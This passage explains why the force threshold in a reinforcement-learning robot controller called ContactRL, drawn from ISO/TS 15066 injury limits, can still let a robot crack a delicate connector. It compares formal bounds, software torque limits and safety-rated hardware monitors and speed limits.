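The 50 N threshold in *ContactRL* comes from earlier research on contact between people and robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits on force and pressure for different parts of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates these limits. They are meant to prevent pain and injury, so a robot could meet them and still crack a connector that tolerates only 5 N.

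A proof about a controller holds only for the model it assumes. The bound $k_p\Delta$ follows from simple algebra and is correct for the spring model, whatever the policy has learned. It doesn't account for a wrong gripper weight, a collision or a fault in the control software. Measurements include any of these effects that occur during the test, but a test without violations can't rule out one in the next attempt.

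Software limits are a useful second defence against ordinary mistakes. Learnsyslab's documentation describes an impedance controller that limits each torque command and its rate of change. Franka's control interface has a command that sets the thresholds for detecting contacts and collisions. But if the learning program can change a threshold, or runs on the same computer as the code that enforces it, one fault could disable both the policy and its protection.

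Safety-rated hardware addresses that risk. It monitors the robot separately from the learning program, and its designers must show that specified faults lead to a safe stop. But a force monitor can trigger a stop only after the force has risen. In the 0.25 m/s collision, the force climbs from 3 to 5 N in 0.16 milliseconds, so a monitor set at 3 N would have almost no time to act. A safety-rated speed limit can act before the plug touches anything. For the connector, that limit would have to be a few millimetres per second near the socket, far below a robot's normal speed around people.
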